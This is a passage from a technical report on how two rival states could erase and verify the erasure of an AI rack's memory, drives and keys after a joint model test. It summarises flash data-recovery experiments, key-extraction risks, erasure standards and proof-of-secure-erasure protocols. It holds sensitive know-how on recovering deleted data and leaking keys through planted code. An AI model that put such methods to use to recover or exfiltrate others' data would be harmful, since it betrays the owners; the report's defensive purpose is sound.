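This shuffling requires spare space. The drives in the 2011 study contained 6 to 25 per cent more flash than their advertised capacity. On a 1 TB drive, that would be 60 to 250 GB that no ordinary command can address. The lower figure is enough for at least 3,000 copies of the test items, and the upper figure is enough for a quarter of the weights.

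The drive's controller stops using blocks that have become unreliable, but those blocks may keep the last data they held. Ahn and Lee (2022) warn in *Security of IoT Device* that an attacker who takes over the controller and its tables can read these blocks without removing the chips. When a user deletes a file, modern systems send the drive a command called TRIM to tell it which addresses are no longer in use. Ahn and Lee argue that TRIM gives little security, because manufacturers that want to guarantee a certain lifetime will let the drive act on it only rarely.

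### Drives that failed to erase themselves

To find out what erasure leaves behind, Wei and colleagues filled drives with a recognisable pattern, applied an erasure method, took the drives apart and read the flash chips directly. Their chip reader cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler one would cost as little as $200, so a custodian could run the same test without a large laboratory.

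Many drives have a built-in command that orders the controller to erase everything. Eight of the twelve drives in the study supported it. One of the eight encrypted its contents, so the researchers could not tell whether the erasure had worked. Of the other seven, four erased themselves reliably. Two failed unless their firmware had restarted recently, though they correctly reported the failure. The last drive reported success but left all its data intact, and a computer could still open its file system.

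Overwriting an entire drive twice was usually enough to erase it, because this also filled most of the spare space. But after twenty passes, one drive still held about 1 GB of the original pattern, which was 1 per cent of the total and enough space for fifty copies of the test items. Writing in random order was so slow on some drives that a single pass would have taken up to 121 hours.

Attempts to delete single files did much worse. The researchers tried more than a dozen overwriting procedures, many of them from government standards, and every one failed on at least some drives. The worst run on an internal drive left between 4 and 76 per cent of the file, depending on the procedure. If the file had held the 10,000 test items, roughly 400 to 7,600 of them would have survived. Deleting small files and then overwriting all the free space 100 times still left 79 to 87 per cent of the deleted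 data on one drive. The team also put seven flash chips into a machine that erases hard drives with a strong magnetic field. All seven kept their data, because flash does not store data magnetically.

Twelve models are a small sample, and these drives are at least fifteen years old, so current drives may well be better. But because one drive falsely reported success, neither state should accept a drive's own message as evidence of erasure. One bad firmware version can also make a command fail even if it works on every other model. Wei and colleagues concluded that users have to test each implementation before they trust it.

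Some evidence suggests that poor erasure remains common. Buddhanoy (2026), in *Security Vulnerabilities in 3D NAND Flash Memory*, cites a report that 42 per cent of used drives bought on eBay still contained recoverable data, although the sellers had described them as sanitized. The report came from Blancco, which sells erasure software. Buddhanoy also cites a study that found other people's data on more than 12 per cent of 614 supposedly new USB sticks. Careless sellers probably explain many of these cases, so they are weaker evidence about a procedure that two suspicious delegations watch.

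### Traces in cells that the drive has cleared

A flash page that reads as blank may still hold some information. Each cell stores an analogue amount of charge, which the chip reads as a digital value, so two cells that both read as 0 can hold different amounts of charge.

Hasan and Ray (2020), in *Data Recovery from “Scrubbed” NAND Flash Storage*, recovered data deleted by scrubbing, which turns all the remaining 1s in a page into 0s to clear it without erasing its block. The page then reads as all zeros, but the original zeros have been losing charge since they were written, while the new ones are fully charged. Hasan and Ray used this difference to tell them apart.

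To tell the older zeros from the newer ones, the researchers started a normal block erasure and interrupted it partway. The older zeros were weaker and flipped to 1 first, so the pattern of flipped bits revealed the original data. Before scrubbing the test picture, the researchers had heated the chips to 120 °C for three hours to imitate long storage. They recovered 77.5 per cent of the bits correctly on a Toshiba chip and 53.7 per cent on a Micron chip, where guessing would have given about 50. Two other chips finished erasing too quickly for the equipment to interrupt them, so the failure to recover their data does not prove them safe.

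A recognisable portrait needs far less accuracy than a text does. If 77.5 per cent of the bits are right and the errors are random, only about 13 per cent of 8-bit characters survive intact, so a test item would be unreadable. The custodian could recover more if the drive still held several old copies. With 15 equally damaged copies, a majority vote on each bit would get about 99 per cent of the bits right and restore about 93 per cent of the characters. That assumes the errors fall in different places in each copy, which nobody has shown for this attack.

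The two states can avoid scrubbing. Both want the drive completely empty, so erasing every block is the obvious choice. Scrubbing is attractive mainly because it spares the other data in a block. Buddhanoy, Milenkovic and colleagues (2025) note in *Page-overwrite data sanitization in 3D NAND flash* that quick deletion is hard because flash writes and erases in units of different sizes.

Buddhanoy challenges even that. Her dissertation reports the recovery of about 80 per cent of the data from a fully erased chip with 176 layers of cells, and about 70 per cent from an older one with 64 layers. If this counts correctly read bits, guessing would again score about 50 per cent, which makes the results less dramatic than they sound. The procedure had six steps:

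1. She wrote a picture to the chip.
2. She heated the chip to imitate long storage.
3. She erased the block, after which every cell read as 1.
4. She filled the page with zeros, to put all the cells into the same digital state.
5. She heated the chip again, which made cells with different histories lose charge at different rates.
6. She read the page repeatedly while shifting the voltage that separates a 0 from a 1, until the old picture appeared.

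She attributes the effect to charge that spread sideways within the storage layer over the long storage period, to places where erasure did not fully remove it. In a second type of cell, which stores its charge in separate islands, the picture reappeared even after five more rounds of writing random data and erasing it. Her experiments covered chips that stored one or two bits per cell. Modern drives increasingly store three, which packs the charge levels closer together and might make such traces harder to read.

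Both recovery methods need data that has stayed in place for a long time, or heat that has the same effect. Hasan and Ray write that if deletion follows soon after writing, the old and new zeros are hard to distinguish. The weights and test items would be on the drives for perhaps a few days, so prompt erasure should leave much weaker traces than those in these experiments. The two states therefore have a good reason to erase the drives before putting the rack into a joint store, because the traces would have time to form if the data stayed there during, say, a five-year dispute over erasure.

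Flash chips also scramble what they store with a pseudorandom sequence, much as memory controllers do, but a custodian can remove this layer. *Descrambling the Scrambler* reports that sequences extracted from commercial chips were the same in every chip of a given part number, so anyone could learn them from a chip bought in a shop. Neither flash experiment would reveal anything useful about data that the TEE had properly encrypted before it reached the drive, because the custodian would need the key to read it.

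### Keys burned into the processor

NVIDIA burns a secret device identity key into fuses in each H100 during production, and this key is used to prove that the chip is genuine. According to Gu and colleagues, the key is different for every accelerator and cannot change, and only one of the chip's internal security processors can read it. Whenever the accelerator starts, it combines this key with fingerprints of its firmware to derive another key, which it uses to sign its reports to users.

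No reset or erase command removes the fused key, because without it the accelerator could never again prove its identity. The key contains no weights or test items, so its value to a custodian depends on what else it unlocks.

Extracting it would be difficult. Gu and colleagues describe opening the chip's package and probing the inside as technically challenging, with a high chance of destroying the chip. NVIDIA does not claim that its protected mode withstands such an attack. The difficulty and risk would deter a thief in a busy data centre, but a custodian with 13 accelerators can ruin several while it learns, and can wait ten years for better instruments.

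A custodian may have easier ways to extract secrets than opening the accelerator. Researchers published several physical attacks on trusted execution environments (TEEs) in 2025 and 2026, which suggests that possessing the machine gives an attacker a serious advantage. The accelerator also depends on the central processor's TEE, which handles all the secrets before they reach the accelerator. Gu and colleagues cite many recent flaws in Intel's and AMD's TEEs. Manufacturers can fix many such flaws with new firmware, but a custodian can leave the old firmware installed and try each newly published attack against it.

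### What the custodian could do with an extracted key

Any data that remained in the HBM could be read without the key. Gu and colleagues state that the accelerator must hold code and data in readable form in its own memory while it works on them. At least for the H100, this is better evidence than the Blackwell speed study's remark that GPU memory is encrypted. The developer state should therefore assume that only the package and the loss of power protect weights in the HBM.

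A recording of the encrypted traffic would be a more promising target. The host of the test could record everything the delegations send to the rack and everything that passes between the central processor and the accelerator, and the weights travel over both routes. If the software had encrypted each session's key with one of the machine's permanent keys, anyone who extracted that permanent key years later could decrypt the whole recording.

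A well-designed connection prevents this with a property called forward secrecy. Both ends invent random numbers for one session only, use them to agree on a key, and delete them afterwards. The permanent key merely signs the messages, to prove who sent them. The usual method is the Diffie–Hellman exchange, which works like this with unrealistically small numbers:

1. Both ends publicly agree to use the numbers 5 and 23.
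2. The delegation's computer secretly picks 7, calculates 5^7, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 17.
3. The rack secretly picks 3, calculates 5^3, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 10.
4. The delegation's computer calculates 10^7 and the rack calculates 17^3. Both divide by 23 and get the same remainder, 14, which becomes the session key.

The recording contains 5, 23, 17 and 10, but not the secret numbers 7, 3 and 14. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, no known method on ordinary computers can calculate the secret ones from the recorded ones. The fused key doesn't help either, because it was not used to compute the session key.

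On the H100, the driver and the accelerator negotiate a master secret at the start of a session and derive all the other keys from it, 44 keys in total by Gu and colleagues' count. Before the test, the two states should check that this negotiation and every network connection to the rack use one-off numbers, and they need both ends to delete those numbers. NVIDIA's patents describe a reset that deletes the session keys and wipes the accelerator's memory before the memory becomes accessible again, but the firmware that would do this is closed-source.

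Forward secrecy also fails if someone can solve the mathematical problem behind the key exchange. A large quantum computer could do this for Diffie–Hellman from the recording alone. A developer state that wants its weights to stay secret for decades would need a key exchange designed to resist quantum computers, or a rule against recording that it can enforce.

Some of the recording can be read without a key. Gu and colleagues found that most of the housekeeping data around the commands to the accelerator is unencrypted, and that the time a large transfer takes gives an indication of its size. This would not reveal any weights, but it might add to what the performance logs show about the model's design.

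The files on the drives could be more exposed than the traffic. If the TEE encrypted them with a random key that existed only in protected memory, the fused key does not help decrypt them. But some processors can derive a storage key from their fused secrets, so that a program can read its own files after a restart. Anyone who extracts those secrets can calculate the storage key again. The agreed software should therefore use only random keys for the drives, and both sides can check this in the source code before they approve it.

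The custodian could also use the fused secret to impersonate the accelerator in the next test. It could derive the signing key for any approved firmware and produce a report with a valid signature for a machine that runs the custodian's software instead. The other state's computer would accept the signature and send its secrets to that machine.

To prevent this, someone has to withdraw the device's identity. NVIDIA runs an online service for checking whether a certificate is still valid, and the H100's verification software uses it. The two states could ask NVIDIA to cancel the certificates of all 13 accelerators on the day the test ends, before any laboratory has had time to extract a key. A state that does not trust an American company to do so could keep its own list of rejected devices, since each certificate identifies one chip. The accelerators would still work, but nobody who checked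 the certificates would accept them for confidential computing, which would lower their value for reuse.

Withdrawing these 13 identities does not stop a state from buying another H100, extracting its key and impersonating that chip. Both sides would do better to agree before each test on a short list of accepted devices and reject every other chip, even one with a genuine certificate. The list should exclude any accelerator that one side has had access to without the other present.

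## Erasure methods and the standards that govern them

Engineers have five main ways to erase memory. They can remove the power, overwrite the data, erase whole blocks of flash, destroy an encryption key, or zeroize the secret values inside a security device. Each method works on only some parts of the rack.

Most of the relevant rules come from two American agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issues guidelines for civilian government offices, and many companies also follow them. Revision 2 of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) came out as a public draft in July and in final form on 26 September 2025, replacing Revision 1 of December 2014. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, sets stricter rules for itself and its contractors in its *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026),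 dated 19 February.

### Removing power and overwriting

Shutting the machine down and unplugging it erases the HBM, main memory and caches, but the drives, firmware chips and fuses keep their data.

NSA accepts this method for DRAM, SRAM and one type of reprogrammable chip. Staff must also remove any backup batteries, hold down the power button to drain the capacitors, and wait an hour. An hour is ample at room temperature, since the slowest module in 3mdeb's tests was blank after two minutes. But at −50 °C, where a charge lasts 43 minutes on average in the simple decay model, about a quarter of the charged cells would still hold their charge after an hour. The manual sets no minimum temperature, presumably because NSA's staff have no reason to chill their own memory, but two rival states should set one.

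Some newer types of memory, including magnetic, ferroelectric and resistive RAM, work like ordinary RAM but keep their data without power. The NSA requires staff to treat them like flash. If staff cannot identify a chip, they should ask the manufacturer for a statement of volatility.

A program overwrites data by sending ordinary write commands with zeros or random values. In working memory, the new value replaces the old one in the same cell. If an accelerator could write 3 TB per second, it would fill its 80 GB of HBM in about 27 milliseconds. Ageing may leave slight traces of the old values, and overwriting misses any memory that the program cannot address.

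Overwriting a flash drive leaves old copies of the data behind, some of them in spare flash that the user cannot reach. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against the old practice of overwriting hard drives many times, up to 39 in some procedures, because the extra passes add very little protection.

### Block erase and cryptographic erase

For a block erase, the computer sends the drive a sanitize command. The drive's controller then applies a high voltage to the flash blocks, including spare blocks that ordinary commands cannot reach. This pulls the trapped charge out of the cells, so they all read as 1.

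Erasure may leave faint traces where data stayed in place for a long time, or whole blocks if the firmware skips those it has retired as faulty. Chandramouli and Hibbard acknowledge that users must trust the vendor to have implemented the erasure command properly. One drive that Wei and colleagues tested reported success but had erased nothing.

Cryptographic erase needs a drive that encrypts everything it stores. The drive's controller destroys the encryption key and leaves the encrypted data in place. If the drive held all the weights, the controller would erase only the 256 bits of a typical key and leave 8 trillion encrypted bits. Cryptographic erase usually takes a fraction of a second, while other methods take longer as drives get larger.

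The remaining encrypted data is unreadable as long as the cipher is strong and nobody has a copy of the key. But a 256-bit key is only 64 hexadecimal characters, so a guard could copy it onto a slip of paper.

A list of passes and fails for all 10,000 test items could also hold the 256-bit key 39 times. If planted code could set 256 of those results, the custodian could read the key from the published list and decrypt the drives. If each test released only a single score of about 10 bits, leaking the key this way would take 26 tests. States that rely on cryptographic erase therefore have a good reason to release only the score.

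### Zeroization under FIPS 140-3

Cryptographic erase depends on the device actually destroying the key. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules (chips, cards or programs that handle keys), covers this step. It takes its detailed requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790.

Every module must offer a way to erase its unprotected keys so that nobody can retrieve them. Typically, the operator gives a command and the module overwrites the cells that hold the keys. The requirements become stricter over four levels:

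- At Level 1, the operator may erase the keys by following a written procedure.
- From Level 2, the module must do the work itself and report when it has finished.
- From Level 3, opening a cover or door must also trigger the erasure.
- At Level 4, the erasure must be immediate and impossible to interrupt.

Zeroization cannot erase a copy of the key that has already left the module. On the H100, it also leaves the fused identity key in place. A FIPS 140-3 certificate covers a product's design, so a delegation would still have to check that the unit in the rack matches the product the laboratory tested.

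### Clear, purge and destroy

Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish three levels of sanitization by the attacker that each should defeat:

- Clear: Someone erases all the storage that a user can address. This protects against an attacker who uses only the device's normal interface.
- Purge: Recovery is infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, but the device may still be usable.
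- Destroy: Recovery is equally infeasible, and the device can never store data again.

Clearing is too weak for the rack's drives, assuming that a nation-state has access to a laboratory that can recover cleared data. The two states must therefore choose between purging the drives and destroying them.

The same technique can achieve different levels of sanitization. Overwriting a drive with ordinary write commands only clears it, but a dedicated sanitize command that overwrites all of its storage may purge it.

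The final text of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, Revision 2, concentrates on how an organisation should run a sanitization programme and gives less technical instruction than Revision 1. For nearly all techniques other than cryptographic erase, it refers readers to the engineering standard IEEE 2883, NSA's specifications, or a standard the organisation has approved itself. Two states could both claim to follow Revision 2 and still erase their drives differently, so their agreement should name the exact technical standard and command.

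NIST kept cryptographic erase in the guidelines and expanded the advice on it. The final text refers to ISO/IEC 19790 for erasing the keys and clarifies when a key managed outside the device may be acceptable. In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend considering the method under these conditions:

- All the data was encrypted before it reached the storage device.
- The user knows where the device keeps the key and can erase that location.
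- The user can erase every copy of the key, as well as any other keys that protect it.
- The device offers a clear command for the operation.

The guidelines rule out destroying the encryption key as a way to purge a device if sensitive data may have been on it before encryption began. Anyone who finds a backup copy of the key can recover the data. Encryption software often keeps the key in a file on the same drive, so the guidelines recommend adding a second method of erasure unless the organisation is confident that it can destroy every copy.

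A random key that exists only inside the TEE would meet these conditions if the TEE works as designed. Chandramouli and Hibbard add that cryptographic erase may be the only option for cloud storage, where the customer cannot reach the physical drives. The outside evaluators in the 2026 pilot were in a similar position because the test ran in Google's cloud.

### Checking that the erasure worked

Revision 2 distinguishes verification from validation more clearly than its predecessor did. According to Blancco, verification confirms that the operation finished, and validation confirms that the data is gone.

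In the draft, verifying a software-based erasure mainly means reading the completion status, looking for errors and checking the device's health. The drive that falsely reported success to Wei and colleagues could have passed these checks. A delegation can also read the drive back through its normal interface, but the drive's own firmware controls what data is returned.

Cryptographic erase is even harder to validate. Well-encrypted data looks random before and after the key is destroyed, so reading the drive can't show whether the erasure worked. Chandramouli and Hibbard write that confidence has to come instead from checking that the conditions for using the method were met.

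The organisation then fills in a certificate of sanitization, which according to Blancco should list the device's manufacturer, model and serial number, and the sanitization method and technique used. The certificate helps the two states track which drives have been sanitized, but it can't show whether the custodian lied.

### What the NSA manual allows

The NSA defines sanitization as preventing recovery "using any known technique or analysis". NIST defines it relative to a given level of effort, which leaves more room for judgement.

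The manual names only two methods for flash drives and other solid-state devices that keep data without power: grinding the device up in an NSA-approved machine, or burning it at more than 500 °C. It allows further methods that appear on NSA's list of evaluated equipment, but does not itself name overwriting, block erase or cryptographic erase for these devices.

Neither document has specific rules for AI accelerators. Applied to the rack, their general rules would probably mean the following:

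| Part of the rack | NIST guidelines | NSA manual |
|---|---|---|
| HBM, main memory, caches | Remove power or overwrite | Remove all power and wait an hour |
| Solid-state drives | Purge with a suitable sanitize command, or destroy | Grind up or burn |
| Firmware and settings chips | Purge if the chip has a reliable method, otherwise destroy | Grind up or burn |

The rules in the NSA column make the accelerators hard to reuse. An hour without power would sanitize the HBM, but the firmware chips on the same board would have to be removed, destroyed and replaced before the accelerator could start again. The manual also counts read-only memory as solid-state storage, so a strict reader might object to the fused keys, although they contain no data from the test.

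NSA apparently recommends less drastic methods to other organisations. According to Verity Systems, AI data security guidance from an NSA-led group refers to NIST's guidelines for retired drives. Those guidelines allow purged drives to be reused. Rival states would probably regard their weights and test items as closer to NSA's own secrets than to ordinary company data.

### What the SL5 standard adds

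In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe how an AI laboratory could protect its models against the most capable states. They assume attacks comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, so the standard is an obvious place to look for rules on retired accelerators.

The first draft, from March 2026, has ten groups of security controls. None of them is media protection, where NIST's general catalogue of security controls places sanitization, though some disposal rules may belong under one of the ten, supply-chain risk. Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and special hardware, and write that most controls from existing high-security standards are also necessary. A laboratory would therefore probably fall back on the general rules for erasing drives.

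The draft could increase the number of drives that need erasing. It limits how fast data can leave the protected area that holds the weights, and it requires larger transfers to travel on encrypted physical media. Each of those drives must then be erased, kept or destroyed too.

### How NVIDIA accelerators clear their memory

NVIDIA's protected mode includes memory scrubbing, which overwrites memory with zeros when a program no longer needs it. The Fermi and Kepler GPUs that Di Pietro and colleagues tested left such memory readable to the next program. Gu and colleagues traced scrubbing on the H100 by intercepting the functions that the driver uses to sign commands:

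1. When software releases memory, the driver prepares commands to fill it with zeros, dividing a large area into smaller chunks.
2. The driver signs the commands with a key that it uses only for scrubbing, and places them in a part of main memory that the host can read.
3. SEC2, a security processor inside the accelerator, checks the signature and writes the zeros.
4. SEC2 signals the driver after each chunk. After the last one, the accelerator also flushes its caches and reports that it has cleared the whole area.

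The signatures prevent the host from changing the commands, although it can still read them and see when scrubbing happens. The signals in step 4 have no such protection, because SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it. The host can therefore tamper with the message that the work is complete. If it also held back the commands, the driver might treat the memory as empty while the weights were still there. Gu and colleagues report the weakness but do not demonstrate such an attack.

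They could observe the driver's side of the process, but the firmware that writes the zeros is closed-source. Their results do not establish that the zeros reach every cell or that other stores inside the chip are empty. Their test system also supported protected mode on only one H100 at a time, while the model in the running example needs 13.

Cutting the power avoids most of these doubts, because HBM then loses its contents whether or not the scrubbing worked. Scrubbing matters more when the accelerator stays on for the next user, as it presumably did in the cloud pilot. In a test between rivals, scrubbing is best used as an extra precaution before both delegations watch the power go off.

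### Arranging the test so that little needs erasing

Chandramouli and Hibbard advise owners to plan for erasure when they choose the equipment. The two states can do the same, and the most effective measure is to leave the drives out of the rack. The machines could start from a read-only copy of the agreed software and load everything else over a network. Reloading 1 TB of weights after a crash would take 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second.

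The developer state could keep the weights on its own storage machine outside the rack and take that machine home after the test. The connection would have to carry data only towards the rack, so that no test items could reach the storage machine.

If the hardware has no drives, the accelerators need enough memory to hold everything. Thirteen H100s have 1,040 GB of HBM, and the weights take up 1,000 GB. The remaining 40 GB may not be enough for the key-value cache and other working data, so the states should add an accelerator or two. They should also switch off the functions that write memory to storage when it fills up or when a program crashes.

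If the test needs drives, the software should encrypt everything from the first write with a random key that exists only in volatile memory. The key is safer in the processor's internal memory than in DRAM, where an attacker might reconstruct it after it has partly decayed. Cutting the power then also performs a cryptographic erase of the drives. However, a power failure during the test would make everything on them unreadable, and keeping a backup key to prevent this would weaken the erasure.

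Logs should be limited too, because test items could be hidden in them. If the management controller recorded a two-byte temperature for each of the 13 accelerators every second, a day's log would take up 2.2 MB, enough space for about 1,100 test items. With one reading per minute, it would take up 37 kB, enough for about 18. The states should agree in advance which values to record, how often and how precisely, and keep even those logs in volatile memory where they can.

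Engineers can write-protect the firmware chips before the test if the hardware allows it. They can also copy the chips' contents before and after the test and compare the copies. An external reader attached directly to the chip is safer for this than software on the rack, because planted code could return a clean copy in place of the real contents.

At the end of the test, the order of the steps matters:

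1. The agreed software destroys any storage keys. This protects the drives if a delegation walks out or something fails later.
2. It overwrites the main memory and the HBM.
3. Engineers send a block-erase command to any drives.
4. Both delegations watch as engineers unplug the rack, remove the batteries and check for hidden power supplies. They then wait an hour at a normal temperature.
5. Engineers read the firmware chips and compare them with the copies from before the test.

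If the rack contained no drives and the small chips had no unexpected changes, the states would have far less reason to destroy the expensive accelerators.

### Rules for owners who want their data gone

All these standards assume that the owner of the equipment wants the data erased. NIST's guidelines call for an organisation to judge how sensitive its own information is and whether the device will leave its control. Under NSA's rules, the owner weighs the risk before declassifying what remains of a device. FIPS 140-3 relies on the module or its operator to erase the keys.

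NIST's control catalogue comes closest to addressing distrust. One of its optional rules, which STIG Viewer reproduces, requires two technically qualified people to carry out the sanitization together. Both work for the same organisation, so the rule protects against mistakes and a disloyal employee, but not against an organisation that wants the erasure to fail.

After a test between states, the custodian of the hardware may want test data to survive erasure. If the developer state keeps the rack, it benefits from every test item that remains on it. It could supply drives with firmware that reports an erasure without performing it, or keep a copy of an encryption key. It could then follow the published procedure in front of the other delegation and sign an accurate certificate stating which command its engineers had used.

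The two states could adapt the two-person rule by appointing one engineer from each side. Both engineers would see the command go to the drive, but neither could see what the controller did with it. If the states do not want to rely on the device's own software, they can erase the working memory by removing power, but under these standards their only option for the flash drives is physical destruction.

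## Proving to a rival that memory has been erased

To get evidence that a machine's memory has been erased, a delegation can fill it with random data and later ask for the data back. If the machine returns everything correctly, it had no room left for the weights or the test items. Cryptographers call this a proof of secure erasure. It works even if the machine's software, including its firmware, is malicious, provided that the delegation knows how much memory the machine has and the machine gets no outside help.

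The verifier is the party that checks, and the prover is the device that has to fill its memory. If the developer state keeps the rack, the testing state is the verifier and uses a computer it brought. If a third party keeps the rack, the two states can run the proof in turn, each with its own random data. Code planted by one state might be able to predict that state's data, but it could not predict the other's.

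### Why a full memory has no room for old data

Take a device with only 8 bits of memory. The verifier picks one of the 256 possible patterns at random, sends it and asks for it back. A cheat who wants to keep 3 bits of old data has 5 bits left, which can distinguish only 32 patterns. The device can therefore answer correctly for at most 32 of the 256 patterns, or one in eight. In general, a device that keeps y bits of old data passes with a probability of at most

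2^(−y)

A cheat who keeps even one 16,000-bit test item has a 2^(−16,000) chance of passing, which is effectively zero. Faster processors or better compression do not help, because random data contains no pattern to exploit.

Trujillo-Rasua's *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines secure erasure as requiring that, at some moment in every successful run, the verifier and the prover hold the same value, which must be as large as the prover's writable memory. Sending random data and getting it back is enough to meet this requirement.

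The 13 accelerators in the running example's rack have 1,040 GB of HBM in total. A connection of 100 gigabits per second could fill that memory in 83 seconds and read it back in another 83.

However, the read-back gives planted code a way to leak secrets. If the testing state is the verifier, the code could send it the weights in place of the random data. The proof would fail, but the testing state would have its rival's model. The states can avoid this by cutting the power for an hour before the proof, so that the HBM no longer contains any weights when the read-back starts.

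The prover can also return only a short fingerprint of the data instead of all of it. Perito and Tsudik, who published the first proof of secure erasure in 2010, used this method, as Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) explain in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*. The prover calculates the fingerprint, an HMAC, from the data and a key, which is the last part of the data to arrive. The calculation cannot begin without the key, so the prover has to store everything until then. A 256-bit fingerprint can carry almost no information out of the room, but one faulty memory cell changes the whole fingerprint, while in a full read-back it would show up as a single wrong bit.

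### Help from another computer

Perito and Tsudik wanted to remove malware from small, cheap devices such as wireless sensors. A malicious device could defeat their protocol by keeping its old data and passing the random data to another computer, which would work out the answer. Most designers therefore assumed that the device was isolated during the proof. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues call this cumbersome because it takes radio jamming or a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals). Isolation is easier for two delegations with a single rack, since they can unplug every cable except the verifier's and put the rack in a shielded room.

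Other researchers tried to avoid sending so much data. In 2011 Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs had the verifier send only a short random seed, from which the device calculated the data to fill its memory. The computation required grew with the square of the memory size. Karvelas and Kiayias found a faster method in 2014, but according to Gil-Pons and colleagues it can guarantee the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory, which would leave the erasure of about 969 GB of a 1 TB memory unproven.

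Trujillo-Rasua questioned in 2019 whether isolation was necessary at all, and proposed timing the answers instead. Bursuc and colleagues then worked out how likely a cheat is to succeed against such a protocol. They allow the cheat a helper with unlimited memory and computing power, which may assist at any time except between a question and its answer. The protocol runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends random data, or a seed from which the prover calculates the data.
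2. The prover fills its memory.
3. The verifier picks a location at random, asks for its contents and starts a clock.
4. The prover looks up the contents and returns them.
5. The verifier checks the answer and the time, then picks another location.

A wrong or late answer counts as a failure. A prover that kept old data lacks the right values for some locations, and it has too little time to fetch or recalculate them.

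The deadline determines how close a helper must be to answer in time. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so a deadline of 1 millisecond excludes only helpers more than 100 km away. A second computer in the next building could still answer in time. With a deadline of 20 microseconds, the limit would be 2 km. The two states therefore have to control the cables as well as set a deadline.

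### A graph of hash labels

If the verifier sends only a seed for generating the data that fills the memory, the prover could keep the seed, discard the data and recalculate any value on request. The data therefore has to be slow to regenerate from the seed.

A hash function turns any input into a short output that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. Suppose the prover fills its memory with a chain of these outputs, called labels, each calculated from the one before. A cheating prover could store only every thousandth label and free 99.9 per cent of the memory. To rebuild a missing label, it would start from the nearest stored label before it and calculate at most 999 hashes, which would take up to 24 microseconds at 40.9 million hashes per second.

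Bursuc and colleagues prevent this with a graph, a network in which each label depends on several earlier ones:

L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(p_k))

Here H is the hash function, n is the label's number, and p₁ to p_k are its parents, the labels that feed into it. If the prover should hold m labels and a cheat has room for only s of them, the connections between labels ensure that, whichever labels the cheat stores, at least m − s of the required labels lie at the end of a long path of missing ones. The cheat has to calculate the hashes on that path one after another, so extra processors do not speed up the work.

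Let γ (gamma) be the smallest number of hashes on such a path, and let q be the number that the cheat can calculate before the deadline. The proof is secure if

q < γ

The prover must also be able to build the graph in barely more space than the finished labels take up, because the proof does not cover any extra working memory. Bursuc and colleagues designed their graph so that new labels overwrite old ones during the calculation.

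In their own test, a desktop computer simulated the erasure of only 32 kilobytes, which took a quarter of a second. At that rate, 1 TB would take about three months. Gil-Pons and colleagues ran seven protocols on three real microcontrollers but erased at most 8 kilobytes.

### Amodo Design's experiments

The first tests on AI hardware come from Amodo Design, which wants to use memory wipes to check what data centres do with their computers. *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey, reports the results. The figures here are from the corrected version, because the original left out part of the security requirement when calculating how long a wipe takes.

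The engineers worked with servers containing NVIDIA H200 accelerators. They assumed a deadline of 1 millisecond, which they consider generous, because reading memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and a fast network switch adds only microseconds. The server's ordinary processor calculated 40.9 million hashes per second, so a cheat could manage

q = 40,900,000 × 0.001 = 40,900

hashes before the deadline. Their graph only allows powers of two for γ, and the next one up is 65,536. The condition q < γ therefore holds, but a cheat who can calculate hashes 1.6 times faster would break it. A rival state might well achieve that with better software or a purpose-built chip. Doubling γ to 131,072 would raise the margin to 3.2. By the post's rule for how the work grows, filling the memory would then take only about 13 per cent longer, so two rival states should probably choose a much higher γ than Amodo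 did.

For the accelerator's memory (HBM), the engineers set γ at 32,768. The ordinary processor can calculate 40,900 hashes, so it could rebuild the HBM's labels in time if both memories used the same hash function. The engineers therefore use a hash function that runs fast on ordinary processors for the main memory and one that runs fast on accelerators for the HBM, so that neither type of processor can rebuild the other's labels in time.

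Most of the labels the prover calculates are intermediate steps that it later overwrites. Filling 130 GiB (140 GB) with one large graph would take about 61 hours, because the prover would have to calculate about 9.1 trillion labels to keep 4.4 billion. The engineers therefore divided the memory into small chunks, each with its own graph, and filled many chunks at once.

They estimate from these tests that wiping the volatile memory of a GB200 compute tray would take about 43 minutes (2,565 seconds). The GB200 is a newer NVIDIA system that combines ordinary processors with accelerators. Nobody has reported a complete wipe of one, and the post gives no measured time for the questions afterwards.

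Drives are much slower to fill. A 1 TB drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 MB per second slowed sharply after about 12 GiB and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that rate, filling the 15 TB of drives in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours. This estimate extrapolates from one drive, and filling several drives in parallel might take less time. A rack without drives would avoid the delay.

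Some memory has to hold the wiping program, so not all of it can be wiped. On a Raspberry Pi with 2 GB of memory, the engineers wiped more than 1,900 MB, which left up to 100 MB, enough for five copies of the test items. They expect to leave less than 1 GiB on large systems, but have not shown this. Amodo can probably accept such a remainder, since hiding an undeclared AI project in a data centre requires keeping much more than that. In the running example, 1 GiB could hold 53 copies of the test items, but only about 0.1 per cent of the weights.

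### How many locations to check

The verifier's questions are a random sample, so their number determines how small a remnant they can catch. Suppose that a cheat keeps old data in a share p of the memory. Each question misses that part with probability 1 − p. If the verifier chooses n locations independently, all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of catching the cheat is

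1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95 per cent chance of detecting test items left in memory, the verifier needs about 3/p questions, where p is the fraction of memory the items occupy and is small. The items take up 20 MB of 1 TB, so p is 0.00002 and the verifier needs about 150,000 questions.

| Old data left in 1 TB | Share of the memory | Questions for a 95% chance | Time at 1 ms each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test item (2 kB) | 0.0000002% | 1.5 billion | 17 days |
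| All test items (20 MB) | 0.002% | 150,000 | 2.5 minutes |
| 1 GiB | 0.11% | 2,800 | 3 seconds |
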